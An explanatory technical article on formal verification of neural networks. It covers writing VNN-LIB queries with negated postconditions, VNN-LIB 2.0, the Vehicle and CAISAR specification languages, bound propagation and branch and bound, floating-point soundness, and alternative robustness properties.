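Verifiers usually read two files. One holds the trained network, normally in ONNX, a format for moving models between programs. The other holds the precondition and postcondition, normally in VNN-LIB. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) describes how VNN-LIB builds on SMT-LIB, an older language for asking a solver whether any values satisfy a list of logical formulas.

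A verifier given a VNN-LIB file checks whether some input makes every formula in the file true. To find out whether a postcondition can fail, the user therefore writes the precondition unchanged and negates the postcondition. A result of "unsat" then means the postcondition is proved, and "sat" means it is violated.

### Negating the postcondition

Users have to negate the postcondition by hand, which *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) counts among the format's weaknesses. To negate it, users reverse every inequality and swap "and" with "or". The reverse of > is ≤, so if the postcondition forbids ties, the file must include them among the failures. For an "if ... then" condition, users keep the "if" part and negate only the "then" part.

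Applied to postconditions from the previous sections, the rule gives:

| Postcondition | Failure described in the file |
|---|---|
| A > B and A > C | B ≥ A or C ≥ A |
| s ≥ r − t and s ≤ r + t | s < r − t or s > r + t |
| N > L or N > R or N > SL or N > SR | N ≤ L and N ≤ R and N ≤ SL and N ≤ SR |
| if p ≤ 0.1, then s ≥ −5 and s ≤ 5 | p ≤ 0.1 and (s < −5 or s > 5) |

### A query for class invariance

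Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, give the grammar of the current version. A file opens with a line that starts with `vnnlib-version` and gives the version number. For the small network with the seed (1, 0) and changes of up to 0.2, the rest of the file is:

```
(declare-network small
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [3]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.8))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.2))
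(assert (>= X[1] -0.2))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.2))

(assert (or (>= Y[1] Y[0])
            (>= Y[2] Y[0])))
```

Each operator comes before the values it compares, so the first assertion means x1 ≥ 0.8. Indices start at zero, so `Y[0]`, `Y[1]` and `Y[2]` are the scores of A, B and C. The first four assertions are the precondition, and the last is the negated postcondition.

A counterexample is an input that satisfies all five assertions. None exists, so the correct answer is "unsat", which proves class invariance. If the bounds instead allow changes of 0.3, the answer becomes "sat", and a verifier could return the input (0.7, 0.3).

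Files for real images have the same structure but are much longer. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so its precondition needs 6,144 bounds, and the last assertion needs nine alternatives. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a file of a couple of thousand lines that expresses one line of mathematics. Version 2.0 doesn't shorten such files much, because users still have to write the bounds for each value separately.

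### A query for a steering limit

Wang and colleagues' toy drone network can serve for the steering example. It returns the angle s = x + 2y when x is between 4 and 6 and y is between 1 and 5. At the centre of that family, (5, 3), the angle is 11 degrees. With a tolerance of 5 degrees around this reference value, s must stay between 6 and 16:

```
(declare-network drone
  (declare-input X real [2])
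  (declare-output S real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 4.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 6.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 5.0))

(assert (or (< S[0] 6.0)
            (> S[0] 16.0)))
```

The angle reaches its limits, 6 at (4, 1) and 16 at (6, 5), but never goes beyond them, so the correct answer is "unsat". If the last assertion used `<=` and `>=`, the answer would be "sat", and the verifier would report one of these two corners as a counterexample even though both are within the tolerance.

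Some verifiers don't support strict inequalities. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with the verifier Marabou in *Vancomycert*, and Agate, an entry in the 2026 competition, had the same limitation. Replacing `<` with `<=` in a negated postcondition cannot produce a false proof, because it only adds to the outputs that count as failures, but it can produce a false counterexample at the boundary. One workaround is to move the limits outwards slightly, for example to 5.999 and 16.001, and accept a proof of a slightly looser tolerance.

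### Mistakes in the negation

Suppose the user forgets to negate the postcondition and asserts A > B and A > C. The verifier can then return "sat" with the seed, whose scores are 2, 1 and 0. Anyone who takes "sat" to mean "violated" will conclude that the network has failed, but running the network on the returned input still gives the answer A.

The same mistake is more dangerous if the network wrongly answers B to every input. No input then satisfies A > B, so the verifier returns "unsat", which the user reads as proof that the answer is always A.

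This could easily happen with an example from Demarchi and colleagues, in which a cruise-control network suggests an acceleration, y0. They write the requirement as −3 ≤ y0 ≤ 1. That states the property correctly, but under the competition's convention the file would have to assert its negation, y0 < −3 or y0 > 1.

A user may also reverse the inequalities but leave "and" in place. For the small network, the file would then assert B ≥ A and C ≥ A. C is always less than A, so the verifier returns "unsat" even when the inputs can change by 0.3 and (0.7, 0.3) is a counterexample. For the drone, the file would require an angle both below 6 and above 16, which is impossible, so every network would pass.

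The user can catch these mistakes before a long run by temporarily changing the postcondition to one that the seed is known to violate, such as "B has the highest score", and negating it in the same way. If the verifier doesn't return "sat", something is wrong with the file or the tool.

### What version 2.0 changed

Roy and colleagues list four faults in version 1.0. It had no formal grammar, so developers implemented incompatible variants. It could describe only one network, with one input array and one output array. Users couldn't specify which kind of numbers the verifier should reason about. It also had no formal semantics to define exactly what mathematical problem a file describes.

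The final document for version 2.0 came out on 14 December 2025 (Daggitt, 2025, *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*). It came with ready-made parsers, which Daggitt reports are 2 to 1,000 times faster than those in some existing verifiers. Under version 1.0, each team had to write its own parser.

Every input and output now has a declared number type and shape, so a type-checker can reject `Y[3]` in a network with three outputs, or a comparison between a 16-bit and a 32-bit number. It can't detect a missing negation, because the query is well formed with or without it.

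The new standard also formally defines what a query means. But whether an output satisfies an assertion depends on what the network computes, and ONNX has no formal semantics. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the ONNX documentation for convolution, a basic operation in image networks, contains little more than the statement that the operator takes an input and a filter and computes the output.

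Roy and colleagues list what any model format must supply, including its number types and the mathematical function that each model represents. They define VNN-LIB in terms of that list, so a new release of ONNX doesn't require a new release of VNN-LIB. They also formalised the standard in Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Someone still has to define the meaning of ONNX exactly before the meaning of a particular query is fully settled.

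Version 2.0 also lets a file refer to several inputs and outputs, several networks (or two copies of the same one), and values inside a network. For example, if the small network's hidden values are declared as `H`, a user could assert `(<= H[1] 0.5)`. The verifier then checks whether h2 can be 0.5 or less, which happens exactly when B ties with A or overtakes it.

Both queries above use the number type `real`. Computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results, but many verifiers treat the network as a function on exact real numbers. By writing `real`, the user permits this treatment and accepts that rounding could invalidate the proof. To get an answer about 32-bit arithmetic, the user has to write `float32`.

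The new format's arithmetic is still limited to addition, subtraction and multiplication. A benchmark on electrical power grids needs sine and cosine, so the designers built the calculation into the network itself.

### Which uses of "and" and "or" are allowed?

Accounts of version 1.0 disagree on whether it allows conditions to be joined by "or". Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) write in *The CAISAR Platform* that it allows only conjunctions (conditions joined by "and"). Demarchi and colleagues say that a user can join several safe zones with "or". The competition's rules allow groups of "and" conditions joined by "or", for both inputs and outputs.

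Negation may explain part of the disagreement. The formula from Alberti and colleagues states the property in its positive form, where class invariance needs only "and", while the file states the negation, which turns the "and" into "or". The broader account is still more convincing, because the ban on "do nothing" in ACAS Xu needs "or" even in its positive form, and the competition has a version 1.0 file for it. However, version 1.0 had no formal grammar that could settle the question.

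In version 2.0, users can nest "and" and "or" in any way, but a verifier may support only the competition's form. Rewriting a nested condition into that form can make it much larger. For example, ten assertions with two alternatives each become 2^10 = 1,024 groups.

### Use in the 2026 competition

All 24 benchmarks in the competition's regular track came in both versions. Of the six in the extended track, four came only in version 2.0. These four have 50 instances each, or 200 of the competition's 3,618, and include a nonlinear cruise-control problem and properties of pairs of ACAS Xu networks.

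Ladner and colleagues say that tool developers widely adopted the new format. The regular track is weak evidence for this, because tools could fall back on the version 1.0 file when they didn't recognise something. SobolBox accepted only version 1.0.

The four benchmarks without a version 1.0 file are a better test. α,β-CROWN scored the maximum of 600 points on the extended track, so no tool did better on any of the track's six benchmarks, including those four. PyRAT came third, and its developers extended it to handle several inputs and networks. The organisers want to use only version 2.0 next year.

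### Vehicle and CAISAR

A limit can be written in the wrong unit for inputs as well as outputs. Before a network runs, other software commonly normalises its inputs by subtracting each quantity's training-data mean and dividing by its standard deviation. That step is often missing from both the ONNX file and the VNN-LIB file. Cordeiro and colleagues use "embedding gap" to mean the distance between the problem as people understand it and the numbers the network handles.

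Vehicle is a language that lets users include these conversions in the specification. Suppose the drone's network takes normalised inputs and returns its angle in multiples of 25 degrees. The steering limit could then be written like this:

```
type Input = Tensor Real [2]
type Output = Tensor Real [1]

@dataset
mean : Input

@dataset
deviation : Input

@network
net : Input -> Output

normalise : Input -> Input
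normalise x = foreach i .
  (x ! i - mean ! i) / (deviation ! i)

degrees : Input -> Real
degrees x = 25 * (net (normalise x) ! 0)

validInput : Input -> Bool
validInput x = 4 <= x ! 0 <= 6 and
               1 <= x ! 1 <= 5

@property
withinLimit : Bool
withinLimit = forall x .
  validInput x => 6 <= degrees x <= 16
```

The exclamation mark selects one element of a list, and `@dataset` marks values that Vehicle loads from a file. The last line states the property in its positive form, with the limits in degrees. Vehicle negates the property when it produces queries for a verifier.

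It also converts the limits. If the averages are 5 and 3 and the standard deviations are 2 and 4, both normalised inputs run from −0.5 to 0.5. The output limits of 6 and 16 degrees become 0.24 and 0.64, so a failure is an output below 0.24 or above 0.64. An engineer reviewing the specification can check the limits in degrees without doing this arithmetic.

CAISAR serves the same purpose but builds on Why3, an established platform for verifying ordinary programs. A specification can include calculations on a network's inputs and outputs, or combine several networks. Most verifiers can't read such a specification directly, so CAISAR turns parts of it into extra operations in the network. In one of Alberti and colleagues' examples, two networks' outputs must be within 0.125 of each other whenever all five inputs are between 0 and 1.

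The CAISAR and Vehicle languages can both apply one specification to every item in a data file. Cordeiro and colleagues, who include developers of both, say that CAISAR connects to far more verifiers. Vehicle has the stronger type system, which can detect an array-size mismatch before verification starts. Vehicle can also pass a result to a proof assistant, a program for writing mathematical proofs and checking each step.

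### A limit on a drug dose

Sirman and colleagues used Vehicle for a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. Every 12 hours the network receives the patient's age, weight, body temperature, white blood cell count and blood concentration of the drug, and returns the next dose.

The specification gives the patient's details in clinical units: a temperature of 36.5 to 40 °C, for example, and a weight of 50 to 100 kg. Vehicle loads the averages and standard deviations from files and normalises the values, as in the drone example. The postcondition is that the new dose must not push the concentration above a safe limit:

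current concentration + greatest rise caused by the dose ≤ safe limit.

In the study's model of the body, the concentration caused by one dose D after a time t is

C(D, t) = D × ka / (V × (ka − ke)) × (e^(−ke × t) − e^(−ka × t)),

where ka is the rate of absorption, ke is the rate of elimination and V is the volume through which the drug spreads. The concentration peaks when t = ln(ka / ke) / (ka − ke). This time doesn't depend on the dose, so the greatest rise is simply D multiplied by a constant for each patient, and the postcondition is linear.

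With made-up values of ka = 1 per hour, ke = 0.1 per hour and V = 50 litres, the peak comes after about 2.6 hours, and each 100 mg raises the concentration by at most 1.55 mg per litre. If the safe limit is 20 mg per litre, the postcondition allows a dose of up to about 646 mg when the patient's current concentration is 10 mg per litre, and up to about 65 mg when it is 19.

Vehicle can't calculate the exponentials exactly, so the user supplies a slightly high and a slightly low value for each. The specification combines these values to overestimate the rise. Because ka is greater than ke in this example, it uses the high value of the first exponential and the low value of the second. The approximation can therefore make the limit too strict but not too loose.

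The postcondition "≤ safe limit" had to change because its negation, "> safe limit", is a strict inequality, which Marabou can't handle. The specification instead requires the concentration to stay strictly below the limit. This is impossible for a patient who is already at the limit, even with a dose of zero, so the final specification applies this requirement only up to 99% of the limit. Above that, it requires the dose to be smaller than a tiny amount that the study treats as zero.

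A further proof in Rocq, a proof assistant, extends the result from one dose to any number of doses. It shows that if every dose satisfies the original postcondition and has time to peak before the next, the concentration in the model never exceeds the limit. Rocq accepts Vehicle's result as an assumption without checking it, so an error in Vehicle or Marabou could invalidate the argument.

Vehicle didn't check the units written into the specification. The published specification has separate type names for normalised and unnormalised inputs, but both stand for a list of five real numbers, so the type-checker accepts one in place of the other. In several places, the specification uses the name for normalised inputs with clinical values.

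The study also did not evaluate how well the network treats patients. It aimed to show that a network could meet the specification, and it trained the network on data from 50 simulated patients.

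## How does a verifier check the predicate?

A verifier turns each inequality in the postcondition into a quantity and works out how small that quantity can get across the family of inputs. For A > B, the quantity is the margin A − B, which must stay positive. For the steering limit s ≤ 5, it is 5 − s, which must be at least zero.

Most verifiers first use bound propagation to compute a lower bound on the quantity that the postcondition requires to be positive. A positive bound proves that the postcondition holds for every input in the set, but if the bound is negative, the postcondition may still hold, because the quantity's true minimum can be higher than the bound.

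### Margins instead of separate scores

Take the small network with the seed (1, 0) and changes of up to 0.2. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 run from 0.6 to 1.4, and since neither can be negative, h1 and h2 have the same range. The simplest kind of bound propagation, interval arithmetic, combines the ends of these ranges:

A = h1 + h2 lies between 1.2 and 2.8

B = h1 − h2 + 1 lies between 0.2 and 1.8

The ranges overlap, so they don't prove A > B. But A can only be 1.2 if h1 is 0.6, and B can only be 1.8 if h1 is 1.4. Interval arithmetic keeps a separate range for each score and doesn't track that both scores depend on the same h1.

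Subtracting first avoids the problem. In the margin A − B = 2h2 − 1, h1 cancels, and since h2 is at least 0.6, the margin is at least 0.2. Since A also always scores higher than C in this network, this bound proves class invariance. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, build the subtraction into the network as one more linear layer.

A check that needs less computation uses only the margin at the seed and a limit on how fast the margin can change, known as a Lipschitz constant. If the margin is greater than the constant times the permitted distance, no input within that distance can change the class. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, calculate the constant by multiplying together the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch a distance. In the small network, the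 first layer stretches distances by at most √2, the ReLUs never stretch them, and the final subtraction A − B multiplies changes in h2 by 2. The constant is therefore 2√2, or about 2.83. The margin at the seed is 1, so B can't exceed A within a straight-line distance of 1/2.83, or about 0.35. The corners of the family, its farthest points from the seed, are only 0.28 away, so the class is the same for the whole family.

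This method usually overestimates how fast the margin changes, but it takes only milliseconds per input. It must still handle ties correctly. Tobler and colleagues found that an earlier program certified any output whose scores were all equal, no matter how large the permitted change was.

### Linear bounds

Subtracting in the last layer isn't always enough. Suppose the same hidden values produce a steering angle of

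s = 10 × (h1 − h2) degrees.

The angle at the seed is 0, and the tolerance is 5 degrees. Interval arithmetic bounds the angle between −8 and 8 degrees, which exceeds the tolerance, so the check gives no verdict. However, an angle of 8 would require h1 = 1.4 and h2 = 0.6, and therefore x2 = 0.4, which is outside the family.

Linear bound propagation works with formulas instead of separate ranges. It starts at the output and replaces each value with the expression that produced it, until only the inputs are left. Both ReLUs receive positive numbers throughout this family, so they return them unchanged:

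s = 10 × ((x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2)) = 20 × x2

Since x2 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, the angle lies between −4 and 4, and the verifier has its proof.

If a ReLU's input can be either negative or positive, no single linear formula matches its output. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how the verifier encloses the output between two lines. For an input z between a negative number l and a positive number u,

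α × z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u × (z − l) / (u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. To find an upper bound on the network's output, the verifier uses the upper line wherever a ReLU pushes the output up and the lower line wherever it pushes the output down. For a lower bound it does the reverse.

This happens in the steering example if each input can change by up to 1. Both sums then run from −1 to 3, and the upper line is 0.75 × (z + 1). Substituting the two lines gives

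s ≤ 10 × (0.75 × (x1 + x2 + 1) − α × (x1 − x2)).

With α = 0.75, x1 cancels and the right-hand side becomes 15 × x2 + 7.5, which is at most 22.5. The lower bound works in the same way, and other slopes give wider ranges:

| Method | Range for s, in degrees |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −30 to 30 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | −30 to 30 |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | −25 to 25 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0.75 | −22.5 to 22.5 |
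| True range | −20 to 20 |

The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes automatically to tighten the bounds, hence the α in its name. To draw the lines, it also needs l and u for every ReLU, which it can find by running the same procedure with that ReLU's input treated as the network's output. According to Li and colleagues, one pass takes about as long as computing a gradient during training. The method also works for sines, products and other nonlinear operations if the verifier can enclose them between linear functions.

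### Branch and bound

With a tolerance of 21 degrees, even the best linear bounds in the table are too loose to prove the postcondition, although the angle never exceeds 20 degrees. Splitting the problem into smaller subproblems can make the bounds tight enough. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019) proposed a family of algorithms for doing this in networks such as those with ReLUs, in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*.

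A verifier can check the predicate by splitting on the sign of a ReLU's input. When x1 + x2 is at least 0, h1 equals x1 + x2. Since h2 is never less than x1 − x2, the angle is at most 20 × x2, and so at most 20. When x1 + x2 is negative, h1 is 0 and the angle can't be positive. Together the two cases prove s ≤ 21. A split on the sign of x1 − x2 proves s ≥ −21 in the same way.

The verifier can also cut the family of inputs into smaller boxes. A common rule is to cut along the input that contributes most to the width of the linear bound. Here the bound 15 × x2 + 7.5 doesn't depend on x1, so the verifier cuts x2 at 0. Linear bounds then limit the angle to 20 degrees in the upper half and about 6.7 degrees in the lower half.

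PyRAT's developers split input ranges on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks. An image can have thousands of colour values, so halving the range of one hardly shrinks the set of inputs, whereas fixing the sign of one ReLU's input removes an approximation from every later calculation. But each split turns one case into two, so k undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2^k cases.

The competition results give a rough idea of how much splitting helps. On the regular track, SuperSimple, which doesn't split, reported 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN (1,007 versus 1,182) but only 27% as many proofs (544 versus 1,982). Splitting doesn't account for the whole difference, since only α,β-CROWN used a graphics processor.

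### Why "or" is harder than "and"

If the postcondition joins inequalities with "and", α,β-CROWN adds each inequality to its list of jobs and reports success when the list is empty, as Li and colleagues describe. An input that violates any one of the inequalities disproves the postcondition.

With "or", as in the ACAS Xu ban on "do nothing", different inequalities may hold in different parts of the family. Suppose the small steering network also returns an alarm score, w = h1 − 0.7, and the engineer requires

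if w ≤ 0, then s ≤ 2,

which is equivalent to "w > 0 or s ≤ 2". With input changes of up to 0.2, w can fall to −0.1 and s can reach 4, so neither inequality holds for the whole family. Yet the postcondition does. When x2 is 0 or less, s is also 0 or less. When x2 is 0 or more, h1 is at least 0.8, so w is at least 0.1.

A verifier that bounds w and s separately over the whole family can't find this proof, even if its bounds are exact, so it has to split the family first. α,β-CROWN computes bounds for all the alternatives together on each box, and finishes with a box once the bounds show that one alternative holds throughout it. One split is enough here, but a network may need many if the regions where the alternatives hold have a complicated boundary or barely overlap.

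Counterexamples are also harder to find, because an input must violate every alternative at once. In this example, an attack would have to find an input that gives an alarm score of 0 or below and an angle above 2 degrees.

If a postcondition mixes "and" and "or", the verifier rewrites it as groups joined by "and", with the conditions inside each group joined by "or". It can then check one group at a time.

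### Measuring how far an output is from failure

A postcondition is either true or false, but a margin also shows how close it is to changing. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes the condition as f(N(x)) > 0, where f maps the network's output to a single number. For class invariance, f is the smallest margin. More generally, conditions joined by "and" take the minimum of their values, and those joined by "or" take the maximum.

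For the 5-degree steering limit, f is the smaller of s + 5 and 5 − s. It equals 1 when the angle is 4 degrees and −2 when the angle is 7 degrees. The limit permits an angle of exactly 5 degrees, where f is 0, so the test here is f ≥ 0.

Only the sign of f affects the verdict. The magnitude of f depends on the units, which is awkward for a condition like the one above, where f would have to compare an alarm score with an angle in degrees. A program can still use the magnitude to help decide where to search.

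An attack can use f to look for counterexamples. Projected gradient descent, which α,β-CROWN normally tries first, repeatedly changes the input in the direction that reduces f most quickly. If a step takes the input outside the family, the attack moves it back in. At the seed of the small network, A − B is 1, and the quickest way to reduce it is to lower x1 and raise x2 by equal amounts. Changing each by 0.4 leads to (0.6, 0.4), which is outside the family if each input can change by at most 0.3. The attack then moves the input back to (0.7, 0.3), the counterexample from earlier sections, where the margin is −0.2.

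Branch and bound usually examines cases in the order they arise, but it can use the lower bound on f to choose the next one. Zhang and colleagues favour cases with very negative bounds and cases that have already been split several times, since a failure there is less likely to be a false alarm. In their worked example, the program examines a case with a bound of −2 before one with −1.8 and finds a counterexample in two fewer checks.

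On 690 problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the method was up to 80 times faster than existing tools. It helped most when the postcondition was false. To prove a true postcondition, the program has to check every case, so the order in which it checks them matters less.

Ren and colleagues use the lower bound on f to skip cases. Each split usually raises the bound, so their program estimates how many splits it will take to make the bound positive and tries several at once. On one MNIST network, the bound fell at least once along more than a quarter of the paths, but on the other four networks this happened on fewer than 3%. Across 500 problems, the method reduced average verification time by 17% to 30%, depending on the network.

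### Training a network to meet the postcondition

A graded version of the postcondition can also serve as a training loss. Differentiable logics provide rules for converting a logical condition into a number that training can improve. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, compare several of them. One, called DL2, uses 0 for a condition that is true and a positive penalty for one that is false:

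| Condition | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | a − b if this is positive, otherwise 0 |
| P and Q | penalty for P + penalty for Q |
| P or Q | penalty for P × penalty for Q |

An angle s of 7 degrees exceeds the limit −5 ≤ s ≤ 5 by 2, so its penalty is 2. For "w ≥ 0 or s ≤ 2", the penalties for the two inequalities are multiplied, so an output with w = −0.1 and s = 4 has a penalty of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. If either inequality is true, the product is 0. The penalty stays at 0 once the output meets the condition, whereas cross-entropy loss keeps falling as confidence in the right class rises.

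Other logics use the minimum for "and", as verifiers do. The minimum gives the right verdict but is less helpful for training. If two margins are −3 and −1, raising the second to −0.5 leaves the minimum at −3, so the training score doesn't reflect the improvement. The minimum therefore lacks "shadow-lifting", the property that improving any one part of an "and" condition improves the whole.

Affeldt and colleagues cite a proof that no rule for "and" can combine shadow-lifting with two ordinary features of logic: repeating a condition changes nothing, and grouping conditions differently changes nothing. In DL2, for instance, "and" is a sum, so writing the same condition twice doubles the penalty. Experiments haven't settled which logic works best.

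Vehicle can generate both the training loss and the verifier's query from one specification, so both are based on the same postcondition. Even if the loss reaches 0 on the training inputs, the verifier still has to check the postcondition over the whole set of inputs.

### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

A query with the number type `real` allows the calculations above to ignore rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, however, computing 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right gives 0. Using 64-bit arithmetic or doing the subtraction first gives 1.

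Rounding can affect both the verifier's calculations and the network's. Many verifiers guard against errors in their own arithmetic by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Szász and colleagues point out that this makes the proof valid only for an ideal network that computes without rounding. The deployed network may add numbers in a different order or with a different precision, and its output may then fall outside the proven bounds. They built networks that behaved differently depending on such details, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them.

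Rounding can also break properties that hold in exact arithmetic. Mathematically, the activation function SoftSign never decreases as its input rises, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that a 32-bit implementation sometimes does.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether floating-point rounding can make the Lipschitz check described earlier issue false certificates. The certifier used exact fractions and its code was formally verified, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network. For three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found certified inputs whose class could change, but only at distances of about 0.00000004 to 0.000002. At the distances normally used for these networks, a search of the test images found no false certificates.

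Murray then altered the MNIST network by adding large constants that later calculations almost exactly cancelled. This hardly changed the network in real-number arithmetic, and its test accuracy was still 98.33%, but the rounding errors grew about a million times larger. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and the search found a permitted change that altered the class for 24 of those. The same alteration to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued. Accidental rounding therefore seems a minor risk for ordinary classifiers with large margins, but a proof over real numbers offers little protection if the network came from an untrustworthy source.

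A verifier can allow for rounding by requiring a larger margin. If rounding can shift each of the small network's scores by at most d, the computed margin between A and B is at least 0.2 − 2d, so the proof still holds if d is less than 0.1. Finding a reliable value of d for every input in the family is the hard part. Murray calculates one for networks made of fully connected layers and adds it to the margin that the Lipschitz check requires. This eliminated few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of those lost.

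### Counterexamples close to the limit

Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to check. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it came within a small tolerance of meeting the constraints. This effectively enlarged the set of inputs, so one tool could prove a postcondition while another earned credit for a "counterexample" just outside the original set.

Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026. A counterexample's input must satisfy the precondition exactly. The organisers then run the network on that input with a fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software and check whether the output meets the file's description of a failure. If the output meets it exactly, the counterexample is correct. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, they class the counterexample as "correct with tolerance". The tool still gets full points, but the counterexample can't count as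 evidence against another tool that reported a proof.

Suppose the small network's inputs can each change by up to 0.24999. The smallest value of A − B is then 0.00004, at the corner (0.75001, 0.24999), so class invariance holds. A tool that returns this corner as a counterexample is mathematically wrong, but it still gets full points because B falls short of a tie by less than 0.0001. A tool that reports a proof also gets full points. If a tool returned (0.7499, 0.2501), where B scores higher, the organisers would reject the counterexample because the input lies outside the family.

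The output tolerance is 0.0001, whatever units the network uses. That is a ten-thousandth of a degree for a steering network that returns degrees, and 0.0025 degrees for one that returns multiples of 25 degrees. Both are negligible for steering. There is no equally simple way to check a proof, and the organisers' longer-term goal is to make tools supply proofs that another program can verify.

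## What if "same class" is too strict or too weak?

Class invariance depends only on which class ranks first, so it can fail when the network's output barely changes and hold when the output changes a lot. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an unclear digit that a network classifies as a 7 with 51% confidence. If a small change to the image lowers that confidence to 49% and 9 becomes the top class, class invariance fails. If the change instead raises the confidence to 91%, class invariance holds.

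*Verifying rich robustness properties for neural networks* (Afzal, Akshay and Gupta, 2025) collects several alternatives and checks them all with one method. Below, c is the class the network gives the seed, w is the class it gives a changed input, and confidence is the softmax probability in per cent.

### Postconditions about confidence

Relaxed robustness excuses errors that the network makes with low confidence:

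w = c, or the confidence in w is below τ.

In one of Afzal and colleagues' examples, a CIFAR-10 network correctly classifies an image of a horse with 86% confidence. Changing each colour value by up to 16/255 can change the output to "deer", but with only 24% confidence. Class invariance fails on this image, while relaxed robustness with τ = 80 holds.

Strong robustness also limits how far the confidence in the original class may fall:

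the confidence in c on the seed is below τ1, or (w = c and the confidence in c is above τ2).

The same network's confidence in a ship can fall from 96% to 22% without the class changing. This drop satisfies class invariance but violates strong robustness with τ2 = 30. However, if the seed's confidence is below τ1, the postcondition doesn't constrain the output, so the changed image may get any class.

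Casadio and colleagues describe an earlier version with a single threshold on the true class and no exemption. They recommend a threshold above 50%, because a class with less than half the probability may not be the most probable one.

Smoothness limits changes in both directions:

|confidence in c on the seed − confidence in c on the changed input| < τ.

Limiting the change in confidence to τ percentage points prevents a truck's confidence from starting at 51% and rising to 97% or falling to 4%. But it doesn't guarantee that the predicted class stays the same. With τ = 10, the truck's confidence may fall to 45% while another class rises to 50%.

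Casadio and colleagues also consider limits on the whole list of scores. "Standard robustness" caps the distance between the two outputs at a constant, and "Lipschitz robustness" caps it at a constant times the distance between the two inputs. They used Marabou to test small networks on 200 images from each of two data sets. One network, trained on pictures of clothing, met a standard-robustness cap of 10 on every image but kept the right class on only 34%. This can happen because a class can lose a lead of up to 20 if every score can move by 10. The Lipschitz condition was much stricter, with a cap of 1 at the edge of the family and a smaller cap closer to the seed, and no network met it on any image.

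### Postconditions about sets of classes

Some image datasets have so many similar classes that users count an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's top few. In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) look for a postcondition that matches this standard. The obvious candidate is top-k robustness, which requires the set of the k highest-scoring classes to stay the same.

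Top-2 robustness can be stricter than class invariance. In the small network, if each coordinate of the seed (1.9, 0) can move by up to 0.2, A always has the highest score. But B's lead over C is 2 − h2, which is 0.1 at the seed and turns negative once h2 exceeds 2. At (2.1, −0.2), the scores are 4.2 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.9 for C. The top two have changed from {A, B} to {A, C}, so top-2 robustness fails even though the predicted class is always A.

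Leino and Fredrikson therefore propose relaxed top-K robustness, which requires the top k classes to stay the same for at least one k from 1 to K. For the small network with K = 2, either A must come first, or B must come first with A second. Any family that satisfies class invariance passes with k = 1. The formula lets k differ between inputs, but their certifier uses a single k for the whole family. This is stricter, but it gives the user a fixed set of answers to rely on.

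A user who knows which confusions are acceptable can list them. The simplest such postcondition requires w to belong to an allowed set S, so the highest score inside S must exceed every score outside it. Leino and Fredrikson's affinity robustness requires that, for some k, the top k classes stay the same and all belong to one of the user's groups. Suppose {1, 7, 9} is a group, k can be at most 2, and the seed's top two classes are 7 and 9. The answer may change from 7 to 9 but not to 1, even though 1 is in the group.

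The table compares the postconditions on a seed to which the network assigns 65% confidence for car, 25% for truck and 10% for bird. The thresholds are τ = 80 for relaxed robustness, τ1 = 60 and τ2 = 40 for strong robustness, and τ = 20 for smoothness.

| Postcondition | Car 35, truck 33, bird 32 | Car 47, truck 50, bird 3 | Car 8, truck 90, bird 2 | Car 90, truck 4, bird 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
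| Class invariance | holds | fails | fails | holds |
| Relaxed | holds | holds | fails | holds |
| Strong | fails | fails | fails | holds |
| Smooth | fails | holds | fails | fails |
| Top-2 | holds | holds | holds | fails |
| Relaxed top-2 | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Allowed set {car, truck} | holds | holds | holds | holds |

### From a confidence threshold to a score gap

The set-based conditions need only comparisons between scores, but confidence involves exponentials. Afzal and colleagues replace it with the gap g between the two highest scores. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the winner's exponential gives

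confidence in w = 100 / (1 + Σ e^(−(s_w − s_j))),

where the sum runs over the m − 1 losing classes. The runner-up contributes e^(−g), and no other class contributes more. The sum is therefore at least e^(−g) and at most (m − 1) × e^(−g), so

100 / (1 + (m − 1) × e^(−g)) ≤ confidence in w ≤ 100 / (1 + e^(−g)).

Setting the upper limit equal to τ and solving for the gap gives

δ = −ln(100/τ − 1).

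For τ = 80, δ = −ln(0.25), or about 1.39. The relaxed postcondition fails only if some class other than c leads every other class by at least δ. The method requires τ to be at least 50, since δ is negative below that.

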